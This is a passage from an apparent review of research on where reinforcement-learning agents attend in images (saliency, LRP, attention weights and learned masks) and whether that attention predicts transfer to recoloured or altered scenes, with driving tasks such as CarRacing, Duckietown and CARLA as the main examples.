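where N is the number of frames, x is one frame, o is an object and Sₚ(x) is the saliency of pixel p. In words, the researcher adds up the saliency on each object and averages over the frames. If each map adds up to 1 and the object is the road, h is the average road share.

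Their main results use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Beylier and colleagues run LRP in two stages. They first find how relevant each neuron in the last hidden layer is to the output, and keep the most relevant neurons until these account for 90 per cent of the total. They then trace each of those neurons back to the pixels. The profile becomes

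h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x),

where Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k to the output and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the part of that neuron's own map that falls on object o. Suppose a frame has two such neurons, with relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the bricks hold 0.8 of the first neuron's map and 0.2 of the second's. The bricks then score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54 for that frame.

Every agent in a given game is measured on the same 50 inputs, taken from ten trained and ten untrained A2C agents. Each input contains all the listed objects, without overlaps. Because the images are fixed, any change in the profile during training must come from the network's weights. Using the same images also helps with the worry that a saliency method merely copies outlines from the image, since every agent receives the same outlines. The drawback is that an agent trained with another algorithm may rarely meet these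 situations in its own games. In a Breakout test that used fresh frames at each measurement, some amounts differed midway through training, but the final profiles led to the same conclusions.

### Recolouring the bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, using the same network design for all of them. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, are actor-critic methods. The third, DQN, estimates the return from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The fourth, QR-DQN, estimates a range of possible returns for each action.

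Early in training, all four kinds of agent shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN agents later shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60 per cent of their attention, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO agents. Game scores did not match this split, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400, while DQN scored about 200.

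The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward, Δr = (new reward − old reward)/old reward. Δr + 1 is the transfer ratio, so this was a small test of zero-shot transfer.

| Agents | Attention on the bricks | Δr, bricks recoloured | Δr, score display and wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, QR-DQN | about 60% | close to −1 during training | about 0 |
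| A2C, PPO | about 20% | about 0 | about 0 |

The recoloured score display and wall covered roughly as many pixels as the bricks. This control suggests that the location of the change mattered, not just the unfamiliar colour.

The four algorithms differ in many ways, so something other than attention could have made DQN and QR-DQN fragile. Both learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they reuse many times, so Beylier and colleagues varied its size from 100 to 1,000,000 steps of play. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25 per cent with small buffers to about 60 per cent with large ones, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with the recolouring. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. The comparison within DQN is better evidence than the comparison between algorithms, although it averages only three agents per setting and changing the buffer size may affect more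 than attention.

The size of the loss is harder to predict from these figures. A2C and PPO agents gave the bricks a fifth of their attention and lost almost nothing, perhaps because they used the bricks' position without depending on their usual colour. A profile measures how much an agent depends on a region, but not which property of the region it uses, so it also can't distinguish the two hypothetical CarRacing agents that found the same edge in different colour channels.

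DQN and QR-DQN also favoured the bricks when saliency was measured with plain gradients, with the blur-based method and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, but the amounts varied. For A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did, possibly because saliency from the ball or the score display spread onto them. In the researchers' own version of Pong, all three alternatives put more than 60 per cent of the saliency on the background, which the main profiles leave out. Two agents' shares of saliency on the road are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same saliency method and the same treatment of the background.

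### Two balls and moving buttons

Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to the custom Pong game and trained agents on two versions. In the version where agents gained a point for hitting the new ball and lost one for missing it, they attended mainly to that ball. In the version where it earned nothing, they attended mainly to the original ball but kept some attention on the new one. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly chose the ball that had received more attention, though those trained with the worthless ball still went for it sometimes. Swapping the balls' colours and training new agents did not change the pattern of attention. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), had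 already linked attention and behaviour in variants of Pong. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards also shape attention weights in driving agents.

The experiment with the simulated arm shows that more attention to an informative cue need not mean better performance. The agents trained with moving buttons attended to the buttons more, but scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons. Their task was harder, so the scores do not show that the extra attention hurt them. The difference in attention was significant when measured with LRP (p = 0.009). With plain gradients, it was in the same direction but inconclusive.

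### What a profile can predict for a driving agent

Unlike most of the claims that Atrey and colleagues surveyed, the Breakout result comes with a further, controlled experiment on the agents' play. It supports the prediction that changing how an object looks is likely to hurt the performance of an agent that depends heavily on that object.

These results do not support the broader idea that concentrated attention transfers better. The DQN and QR-DQN agents put most of their attention on one kind of object, and they did worst when that object changed colour. If the researchers had recoloured the ball instead, the performance of the A2C and PPO agents might have dropped more. Similarly, focusing heavily on the road may help an agent when the grass turns red but hurt it when the road turns brown.

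A researcher also has to list the objects in advance. CARLA can label every pixel, and CarRacing has only a few things to label, but a list of road, grass, car and indicators has no entry for the border between road and grass. The researcher could define the border as a band a few pixels wide, but its share of attention would depend on the chosen width. Beylier and colleagues also warn that labels can hide relations such as distances and speeds. A car's distance from the edge of the road is one such relation and may be what an agent needs most for steering.

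Object size also complicates the comparison. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, agents attended to it more even before any training, so at least part of the increase came from the ball's size or the saliency method. The area correction accounts for this only if saliency grows in proportion to area. A direct check is to compare the trained agent's profile with that of an untrained network with the same design, on the same frames. If the untrained network already has a road share of 0.5, a trained agent with 0.55 has learned little preference for the road.

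## What other agents show about where they look and how they transfer

The CarRacing agent of Tang and colleagues attends mostly to the borders of the road, yet its score fell only from 914 to 866 when the researchers changed the colours. Xing and colleagues suggested that attention to the edges of the road makes an agent fragile, which would predict a much larger drop.

### An agent that steers by ten positions

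The agent cuts each frame of 96 by 96 pixels into overlapping square patches, each 7 pixels wide and starting 4 pixels after the last. This gives 23 patches in each direction, or 529 in total, each with 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 colour values. Each row of the attention matrix holds one patch's weights over all 529 patches, which sum to 1. The agent adds up each column to get the total weight each patch receives, and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals.

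The agent then discards the contents of those ten patches too. Its controller, a small network with a memory, receives only the row and column of each patch's centre, 20 numbers in all. The whole agent has 3,667 adjustable parameters, while the PPO agent it was compared with has 445,955. Gradient descent can't easily train a network that sorts and discards patches, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary method. It tries 256 variants at a time, scores each over 16 drives and bases the next batch on the better ones.

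Most of the chosen patches lie on the border of the road, usually the left border, and they move to the next bend shortly before the car turns. The patches with the most votes contain the red and white markers at the bends.

The researchers then changed the game in three ways and tested the agent on each version for 100 episodes, without further training. The first change made the road and the grass lighter or darker by separate random amounts, the second added black bars at both sides of the screen, and the third added a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car. The table also includes two other agents for comparison. The "world model" has an encoder that first learns to reconstruct images, while the genetic-algorithm agent has the same network but evolves all of it together. Transfer ratios are in brackets.

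| Agent | Original | Colours changed | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten positions | 914 | 866 (0.95) | 900 (0.98) | 898 (0.98) |
| PPO | 865 | 505 (0.58) | 615 (0.71) | 855 (0.99) |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 (0.51) | 675 (0.79) | 833 (0.97) |
| World model | 901 | 655 (0.73) | 166 (0.18) | 446 (0.50) |

This result contradicts the idea that attention to the edges prevents transfer, but it is an imperfect counterexample because the colour change is milder than the ones Xing and colleagues used. The change adds a single amount, between −0.2 and 0.2, to the red, green and blue values of each surface, so the grass stays greenish. The amounts for road and grass differ by only 0.13 on average, though a random draw can still be severe. For example, if a road of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) gains 0.2 and grass of (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) loses 0.2, both have a green value of 0.6, and the border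 disappears from the green channel.

The other agents' scores also show that an agent can transfer well under one change and badly under another. The PPO agent's score barely dropped with the blob but fell by two-fifths when the colours changed. The world model had the second-best ratio for the colour change and the worst for the bars.

### Why positions can survive a change of colour

The agent's robustness may come more from what it discards than from where it attends. The 529 patches share 529 votes, an average of one each. Suppose ten border patches have at least 8 votes each and no other patch has more than 3. If darker grass halves the border patches' votes, they still have at least 4 each and remain the top ten. If their order also stays the same, the controller receives the same 20 numbers and steers as before.

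A PPO agent has no such cut-off. Its later layers receive values that depend on the colours, so darker grass can change its steering even if it too relies mainly on the border. A saliency map would not show this difference, just as it would not distinguish the two hypothetical agents that found the same edge in different colour channels.

The other agents help rule out some alternative explanations. Evolutionary training alone doesn't make an agent transfer well, since the genetic-algorithm agent lost the most when the colours changed. Nor does a small controller alone, since the world model's controller has only 867 parameters, compared with 2,483 in the position-based agent's. But the small size of the whole agent could still matter, as could the voting step. A direct test would keep the same ten patches and also pass their colours to the controller. Tang and colleagues describe versions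 that pass on colour histograms or other visual features, but their own agent passes on only positions.

The same design also learned *DoomTakeCover*, a game in which the player dodges fireballs, and attended partly to a portrait in the panel at the bottom of the screen. The researchers suspect that the controller used the portrait as a fixed point for judging its distance from the fireballs. Attending to something irrelevant may not harm an agent that uses only positions, as long as the thing stays in the same place.

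### Changes that defeated the agent

The cut-off can also cause sudden failure. If the border patches in the example dropped to 2 votes, the controller would receive positions from elsewhere in the image and could not detect the error.

When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with online videos, the agent attended to the videos and failed. With random noise in place of the grass, it scored −58, not far above the −100 that a car scores if it never moves.

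The researchers then trained new agents in the noisy game. These agents attended only to the noise but still averaged 452 points with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. A score of 577 corresponds to about two-thirds of the track in a full-length episode. The patches probably revealed where the road was by leaving a gap there, and more patches would outline the gap better. An agent can therefore have a road share of zero and still get information about the road from the image.

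Tang and colleagues concede that their three main tests suit this kind of agent, because the objects it attends to stay largely unchanged. They write that if those objects changed, the agent might do as badly as its rivals or worse.

### Similar accuracy with different attention weights

Agents can also drive about equally well while attending to different things. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared three agents that used the same network and the same training data, real traffic scenes from Waymo, and differed only in their reward. The basic reward penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The second also rewarded progress and penalised leaving the planned route. The third added terms for comfort and speed, and a penalty that grew as the time to a possible collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

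These agents receive a list of 280 tokens instead of an image. Each token describes one item, such as a point on the road, a nearby vehicle at one moment or a point on the route. The researchers added up the attention weights for each category of item.

| Reward | Accuracy | Weight on the route | Weight on road points | Scenarios analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.7% | 7.1% | 63.2% | 3 |
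| Basic + route | 97.3% | 33.5% | 42.7% | 50 |
| Basic + route + comfort, speed, collision time | 97.4% | 16.4% | 52.1% | 50 |

The route accounts for 10 of the 280 tokens, or 3.6 per cent. Even the basic agent gave it twice that share, and the second agent gave it more than nine times as much. Road points make up 71 per cent of the tokens, but all three agents gave them less than that share. Accuracy barely differed between the agents, so comparing it would not have revealed these patterns.

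The figures for the basic agent are the least reliable, because they come from only three scenarios and it crashed in two of them. If accuracy means the share of scenarios without a crash, an agent with 96.7 per cent accuracy would crash in at least two of three typical scenarios only about 3 times in 1,000, so these three were probably unusually hard.

The study also examined whether the agent with the fullest reward gives other road users more weight when a collision is more likely. Across all 3,676 time steps, the rank correlation between risk and this weight was only 0.088. The correlation averaged 0.291 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.125 to 0.442) when calculated separately for each of the 31 scenarios in which the risk varied enough.

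Pooling scenes can hide a relationship because their usual levels of risk and attention differ. Suppose that on a quiet street the weight on other road users is 6, 7 and 8 per cent at risks of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. On a busy street it is 3, 4 and 5 per cent at risks of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The rank correlation is 1 on each street but −0.54 across all six points. In this study, part of the increase from 0.088 to 0.291 also comes from dropping 19 scenarios in which the risk hardly changed.

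The averaging uses Fisher's z-transform, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1. For example, correlations of 0.8 and 0 average to 0.5 instead of 0.4. The same approach would suit a study of road share and driving errors, where differences between bends, straights and weather conditions would otherwise obscure the relationship.

More attention to other road users did not mean safer driving in this sample. The agent with the fullest reward gave them 5.6 per cent of its weight and ended eight of its 50 scenarios early, in a collision or off the road. The agent with the second reward gave them 4.2 per cent and ended none early.

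The study shows that the reward can shape attention, so agents with different rewards are a poor basis for comparing encoders. It does not directly test the road-centre claim, because it uses attention weights over listed objects rather than saliency over an image. It also does not test transfer, because all its scenarios come from the same dataset as the training data.

### Learning from the part of the image that changes

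Song and colleagues built tests in which they knew exactly which part of the observation would transfer. The observation has the form

φ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the true state of the task. The function f stays the same on every level, g_θ changes with the level θ, and h puts the two together. Both parts contain information about the state, but only f remains useful on a new level.

In a linear control problem with 100 useful dimensions and 1,000 that changed, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of changing dimensions, so quadrupling that number would about double the gap.

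An image version compared three convolutional networks on pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, with one half from f and the other from g_θ. The largest network, IMPALA-LARGE, generalised best, followed by IMPALA and then the simpler NatureCNN. The order was the same in *CoinRun*, a platform game with a different layout on every level.

The researchers then showed the networks only the changing half, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. In one such test, NatureCNN memorised 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5. IMPALA-LARGE, the largest network, could not memorise even 2, so it was the least able to exploit the part that would change. An encoder's design may affect both attention and transfer in this way, without either causing the other.

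Training scores again did not predict test scores. Of 16 networks trained on 100 *CoinRun* levels, 13 scored 10.0 in training, but their test scores ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. Song and colleagues also tried to predict generalisation from the sizes of the networks' weights, with little success.

These results support the idea that relying on features that will change harms transfer, but they are not evidence that looking at the centre of the road transfers better than looking at its edges. In *Sonic*, the saliency maps highlighted clouds and background textures as well as the scoreboard, because the scenery moves backwards as the character moves forwards. A driving agent's surroundings move with its progress in a similar way.

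### Learned masks in Duckietown

A more direct link between attention and transfer comes from Duckietown, a simulator in which a small robot car follows a lane. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, trained a second network to mask out as much of the camera image as possible without changing the agent's actions. For an image x and a frozen policy π, the mask m minimises

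½‖π(m ⊙ x) − π(x)‖² + λ Σ mᵢ,

where each mᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The first term penalises any change in the actions, and the second penalises every pixel that stays visible. Raising λ shrinks the mask to what matters most. For this agent, that was the white line at the right edge of the road and the yellow dashes in the middle, especially their inner sides and the parts nearest the car.

The agent trained on one map and then drove on ten, which covered five routes with a plain and a city background for each. It earned a higher return with the masked images than with the full ones on nine of the ten maps. The policy was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that something in the background was disrupting its driving.

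In some failures, the car reached a left-hand corner beside grass and a lake, unlike anything on the training map. The mask gradually moved from the white line to the scenery, and the car got stuck. But this mask comes from the target domain, so the shift could be either a cause or a symptom of the failure.

The researchers also measured the masks, labelling the white line and the yellow dashes as the relevant features. On the training map, they calculated the fraction of the lines that the mask kept and the fraction of the background that it removed. A mask that keeps everything scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a mask that keeps nothing does the reverse, so neither fraction is much use alone. Their product is high only when both fractions are high. The table shows R², the share of the variation in return that each measure accounts for.

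| Measure on the training map | Training map | Corner | U-turn | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines kept | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Background removed | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Product of the two | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

In the table, a measure from the source domain predicts performance elsewhere, which seems to be what a forecaster needs, but every mask belongs to the same agent. Shi and colleagues varied λ to produce different masks and let the agent drive with each one. The correlations therefore show how hiding parts of the image affects one agent, not whether agents with more focused attention transfer better.

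The comparison between different agents was small. An agent trained with PPO beat agents trained with SAC and TD3 on all the maps. The masks of all three kept nearly all of the important lines, but those of SAC and TD3 also kept much more background. This fits the explanation, but with only three agents, each has a one in three chance of coming first by luck.

The Duckietown results support the part of the claim about diffuse attention, since attention to the background went with worse driving. They don't support a preference for the road surface over its lines. The yellow dashes in the middle of the road mark the left edge of the lane for a car in the right-hand lane. The Duckietown maps also differ mainly in background and route, so an agent that depends on the lines is unlikely to drive much worse when the map changes. Repainting the lines would be a harder test for it.

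Shi and colleagues also trained new agents that saw only the pixels a mask kept. In the driving game Enduro, these agents averaged 2,755 points with the learned masks, 1,741 with masks from blur-based maps and 820 with masks from gradient maps. The blur-based maps apparently left out some of what an agent needs to drive.

### Robot arms trained with random colours

Dai and colleagues compared how well agents transferred after training with ordinary visuals or in scenes whose colours and textures changed at every time step. Each agent controlled one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco, and had to reach a red ball. The researchers trained five agents for each setting and tested them on 80 target positions for Fetch and 250 for Jaco. The table gives percentage success rates for the agents that also received joint readings.

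| Test | Fetch, ordinary training | Fetch, random colours | Jaco, ordinary training | Jaco, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Red cube added | 24.3 | 96.3 | 25.8 | 97.0 |
| Dimmer light | 32.5 | 98.3 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Reflective table or floor | 57.0 | 98.5 | 61.8 | 94.6 |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.0 | 15.3 | 39.9 | 35.6 |

Training with random colours helped greatly in the tests with the cube and the reflections. In dim light it helped only the Fetch arm, and when the camera moved it helped neither arm much. The training had never varied the camera position or the light on the target. Jaco agents trained without joint readings succeeded almost every time in the colourful scenes they had trained in, but only 65 per cent of the time in the plain scene.

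The saliency maps did not match these results well. Among the Fetch agents trained with random colours, the map was bright on the red cube for the agent with joint readings but not for the agent without them. Yet the cube reduced the success rate less for agents with joint readings (3.4 points) than for those without (7.0 points). The comparison is rough because each map comes from the best of five agents, while the success rates are averages over all five.

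When a saliency map highlights a distractor, changing the distractor changes the agent's output, but the arm may still reach the ball. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* reports the same gap between sensitivity and transfer in networks that predict reward.

These experiments weaken the general case for judging transfer from a few example maps, but they do not test the road-centre claim, because the robots were not driving.

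### Networks that imitate human drivers

Many studies of image-based driving use imitation, where a network copies recorded human driving and receives no reward. The best-known early example is PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network. Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, made its saliency maps by multiplying together the average activity of its convolutional layers, from last to first. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower parts of parked cars and, on an unmarked road, the grass at the edge.

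The method ignores the layers that turn these features into a steering angle, so the researchers checked the maps by shifting the highlighted regions sideways and leaving the rest of the image in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. This test is stronger evidence than a map alone, but they had first widened each region by 30 pixels. The network's input is only 66 pixels high, so if they measured those 30 pixels on that image, the regions may have covered much of the road as well as its edges.

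PilotNet kept its lane in a wide variety of road tests, with and without lane markings, so an edge-focused network can evidently cope with varied conditions. This counts against the road-centre claim, but the evidence is limited because the study did not compare PilotNet with a network that focused elsewhere, and its training data came from real roads rather than a single visual setting.

Later studies often report attention maps and transfer results without connecting them. *A Brain-Inspired Perception-Decision Driving Model Based on Neural Pathway Anatomical Alignment* (2025) tests a driving model trained by imitation in unfamiliar scenes and weather. Its heat map of one junction highlights the edge of the lane, a pedestrian and the driving area. A map of a single junction cannot show whether this pattern helps the network transfer, so the study is not evidence for or against a link between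 where an agent looks and how well it transfers.

*Latent-WAM* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that Xing and colleagues made. It reports that a training step called geometric distillation concentrates the model's attention weights on lane markings and drivable areas. Without this step, the model attends to scattered parts of the background. The full model also produces reasonable routes in scenes from datasets it was not trained on. This is consistent with a link between focused attention and transfer, but the training step could improve each separately.

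Attention weights in such networks also don't reliably show which part of the image the information came from. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, report that removing the sky, vegetation and building tokens at test time did not improve planning. They explain that the encoder has already mixed background information into every token by that stage. A high weight on a road token may therefore carry information about the sky. In Duckietown, by contrast, the mask hid the background before the image reached the encoder, and the driving improved.

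Zhang and colleagues had more success when they suppressed background features during training. The change improved all six imitation-trained models they tested, by 0.31 to 1.01 points on a benchmark that starts the car from unfamiliar positions. Their main model's score rose from 46.3 to 46.7. This weakly supports the idea that relying less on the background helps an agent generalise, but it doesn't distinguish the middle of the road from its edges.

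*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) reports a much larger gain in CARLA. It uses saliency maps from a vision-language model to guide where an imitation-trained network attends. Compared with plain imitation, the driving score rose from 47.83 to 62.36 per cent on familiar routes and from 12.20 to 30.17 per cent on new ones. The ratio of new-route score to familiar-route score rose from 0.26 to 0.48. This supports a link between attention and generalisation to new routes, though not to new colours or weather.

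## Training agents to depend on fewer pixels, and the effect on transfer

Comparing trained agents can't show whether attention causes good transfer, because the encoder's design or something else may affect both. A better test is to train one kind of agent to depend on fewer pixels and see whether its transfer changes. Tang and colleagues built such a restriction into their agent's network, which kept only ten patches. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) describes SGQN, a method that achieves a similar restriction through training.

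### How saliency-guided Q-networks work

SGQN starts from soft actor-critic (SAC). Its critic is a Q-network, which estimates the return Q from an image s and a possible action a. An encoder f first compresses the image. Ordinary training reduces a loss L_Q, which measures the error in these estimates. SGQN adds two more losses.

Both use a mask computed from a gradient saliency map of the Q-network. The mask M is 1 at the most salient pixels and 0 elsewhere. It keeps the top 5 per cent of pixels in most tasks and the top 2 per cent where the moving objects are small. Multiplying the image by the mask, s ⊙ M, blacks out the other pixels.

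The first new loss penalises the Q-network when blacking out the other pixels changes its estimate:

L_C = E[(Q(f(s), a) − Q(f(s ⊙ M), a))²],

where E is the average over stored images and actions. If the estimate is 80 for the full image and 71 for the masked one, the penalty is 9² = 81. If the masked estimate is 79, the penalty is 1. The network could avoid the penalty by giving every image the same estimate, but then L_Q would be large. The critic therefore minimises L_Q + λL_C, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

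The second loss trains the encoder to retain information about which pixels matter. The researchers alter the image with a function τ, which blends it with a random photograph. A decoder D then has to predict the original image's mask from the encoded blend:

L_SL = E[BCE(D(f(τ(s)), a), M)].

BCE is binary cross-entropy. For each pixel, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the right answer. For a pixel inside the mask, a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one of 0.2 adds 1.61. The loss can be low only if the encoder can still locate the important pixels under the photograph.

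The two losses are meant to reinforce each other. The masking penalty sharpens the saliency maps, which gives the decoder better masks to predict, and the features learned from that prediction improve the next maps. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on reasonably good initial maps, but argue that the method can cope with poor ones.

The mask keeps whatever the network already depends on most, whether or not it will be useful elsewhere. If a *Sonic* agent's saliency map highlights the scoreboard, the masking penalty would preserve the agent's dependence on it.

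### Results with replaced backgrounds

The tests of SGQN used five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk and swinging up a pole on a cart. The agents trained for 500,000 steps against a fixed background. The easy test replaced the background with videos, and the hard test replaced the ground and shadows too. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Method | Easy test | Hard test |
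|---|---|---|
| SAC (plain agent) | 286 | 125 |
| RAD | 568 | 119 |
| DrQ | 622 | 129 |
| SODA | 836 | 430 |
| SVEA | 836 | 468 |
| SGQN | 906 | 748 |

RAD, DrQ, SODA and SVEA all train on altered images. RAD and DrQ only crop or shift them, which helped little on the hard test. SODA and SVEA use the same photograph blends as SGQN, SODA to train the encoder and SVEA to train the value estimate. SGQN led in all five tasks on the hard test, by 14 to 166 per cent.

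The researchers also tested each new loss alone. Dividing the average hard score by the average training score gives a transfer ratio for each version. (The ablation's hard scores differ from those above by a point.)

| Version | Training score | Hard score | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 543 | 126 | 0.23 |
| With masking penalty | 781 | 362 | 0.46 |
| With mask prediction | 940 | 375 | 0.40 |
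| With both | 938 | 747 | 0.80 |

Each loss raises the ratio, and the two together raise it much further. Both also raise the training score, so part of the higher hard score may reflect better control. But better control can't explain the last step in the table, where adding the masking penalty to mask prediction doubles the hard score and leaves the training score almost unchanged.

The pole task allows an even cleaner comparison because all four versions scored between 839 and 863 in training. Their hard scores were 158 for the plain agent, 228 with the masking penalty, 294 with mask prediction and 544 with both. The walking results are less clear because mask prediction alone raised the hard score from 122 to 226 but also raised the training score from 287 to 934, so the transfer ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.24.

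Image augmentation, meaning training on altered images, is harder to rule out. The blended images used for mask prediction resemble the test because both put unrelated scenery behind the moving body. The masking penalty uses no photographs and still doubles the plain agent's ratio. But the mostly black images it uses are also altered, and Bertoin and colleagues describe the penalty as a special case of SVEA's approach.

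The ablation therefore includes an agent that combines SVEA and SODA. This agent uses photographs for both the value estimate and the encoder but has no saliency masks. It scored 401 on the hard test, against 747 for SGQN, so augmentation alone is probably not enough. The ablation has no control that blacks out a random 95 per cent of the pixels, so it doesn't show whether it matters which pixels the mask keeps.

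These experiments are good evidence that training an agent to depend on fewer pixels can improve its transfer when only the surroundings change. They are less directly relevant to the road-centre claim because the walking figure looks the same in training and testing, whereas recoloured grass changes the border that a CarRacing agent may need.

### Distilling a driving agent with cleaner maps

In 2022, Xing and colleagues also used saliency in training, this time with a driving agent. They designed their method, DIGR, to give an agent gradient maps as readable as blur-based ones. It uses distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to copy the actions of a trained one (the teacher).

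The researchers first compute blur-based maps of the teacher, 2,500 of them for CARLA, and scale each so that its largest value is 1. Wherever the teacher's map is at or below 0.1, they penalise the student's gradient saliency. The full loss is

L = E[(1/N) Σ 1(Pᵢ ≤ 0.1) Gᵢ] + α E[KL(teacher ‖ student)],

where N is the number of pixels, Pᵢ is the teacher's blur-based saliency at pixel i, and Gᵢ is the student's gradient saliency there, also scaled to a maximum of 1. The term 1(Pᵢ ≤ 0.1) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, a pixel with P = 0.05 and G = 0.6 adds 0.6 to the sum, while one with P = 0.4 adds nothing. The KL divergence keeps the student's actions close to the teacher's, and α sets its weight.

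In CARLA, the student's gradient maps highlighted nearby vehicles and the kerb instead of the centre of the image, and the student drove about as well as the teacher. On the toy task with the green object, saliency fell from 278 to 0 on empty squares and rose from 56 to 73 on the agent and its target.

DIGR also made agents much more robust to four kinds of adversarial attack, which make small changes to the pixels, calculated to disrupt the agent. Distillation without the gradient penalty helped only slightly. A simplified calculation suggests why the penalty matters. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the output can move by roughly

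ε Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ|.

Suppose 10,000 background pixels each have a gradient of 0.002 and 200 vehicle pixels each have a gradient of 0.01. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, changes to the background can move the output by 0.2, and changes to the vehicles can move it by 0.02. Removing the background gradients therefore takes away most of the attacker's influence.

Xing and colleagues did not test the agents in new weather or lighting, so the study does not measure transfer. Robustness to attack is a poor substitute, because the attacks change each pixel only slightly, whereas nightfall greatly changes most of the image, including the vehicles and the kerb.

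*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that training penalties have become a standard defence against such attacks. One common penalty is the KL divergence between the agent's actions on normal images and on the worst altered ones, and the paper explains why it works. This penalty keeps the actions the same, whichever pixels they depend on.

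### Saliency-guided training in CARLA

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) combines both ideas. Its method, SCPL, applies the masking penalty to both original and augmented images, and adds a KL penalty when the agent acts differently on the two. It also trains the encoder to predict the next latent representation and the reward. On the hard background test, SCPL averaged 853 points, compared with 747 for SGQN.

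They also ran SGQN itself in CARLA, training the agents on a highway at clear noon and testing them in five other weather conditions, some with slippery roads. The table shows the average distance driven without a collision. The averages over the noon and sunset conditions are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Training | Two rainy or wet noons | Three rainy or wet sunsets | Transfer ratio, all five |
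|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (plain agent) | 472 | 387 | 37 | 0.38 |
| SVEA | 297 | 311 | 63 | 0.55 |
| SGQN | 614 | 440 | 54 | 0.34 |
| SCPL | 643 | 503 | 252 | 0.55 |

SGQN drove further than the plain agent in training and in every test, but its transfer ratio was no better. Both agents almost completely failed at sunset. The two ratios, 0.34 and 0.38, are too close to separate with only three training runs per method and large differences between runs, but there is no sign of the improvement from 0.23 to 0.80 seen on the control tasks. The most likely reason is that sunset also changes how the road and vehicles look, so an agent can't avoid the change by ignoring the background.

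SCPL did much better at sunset, but it differs from SGQN in several ways. On the control tasks, the masking penalties and augmented value training together raised the plain agent's hard score from 145 to 733. Adding the action penalty raised it to 819, and adding the prediction task raised it to 853. Because this ablation was run on the control tasks, it doesn't show which part helped in CARLA. SVEA matches SCPL's ratio only because it drove poorly in training.

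Sun and colleagues also compared the agents' saliency maps on the hard background test with the pixels that mattered for the task, using the F1 score, which is high only if a map highlights most of the relevant pixels and few others. SVEA scored 0.462 and SGQN 0.463, although SGQN's average game score was 60 per cent higher. SGQN's lead was slightly larger on another measure of the maps, at 0.862 against 0.833. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap in game scores.

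Their theory points away from attention as well. They prove that the loss of return in new visual conditions is at most

2εγ/(1 − γ)² × KL,

where KL is the largest divergence between the agent's actions in the two conditions and ε is now the largest advantage one action can have over the policy's average. Nothing in this bound depends on where the agent looks. It is also very loose. With γ at 0.99, a divergence of just 0.001 allows a loss of almost 20ε.

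### Masks and segments in unfamiliar scenes

A learned mask can fail to transfer. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that the network computing the mask also receives unfamiliar images in the target domain. If it hides the wrong pixels, the policy cannot recover them.

One study used ten games with varied levels, training agents on 200 levels and testing them on new ones. Adding a learned pixel mask to an agent with attention weights lowered the average test score in six of the ten games, though mostly by small amounts. The study's own method instead removes attention weights between pairs of image regions. In the first layer, each decision to remove a weight depends only on the two regions it connects, so an unfamiliar object elsewhere cannot affect that decision.

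| Game and agent | Training levels | New levels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball, attention weights | 5.33 | 3.85 | 0.72 |
| Dodgeball, with pixel mask | 6.81 | 4.86 | 0.71 |
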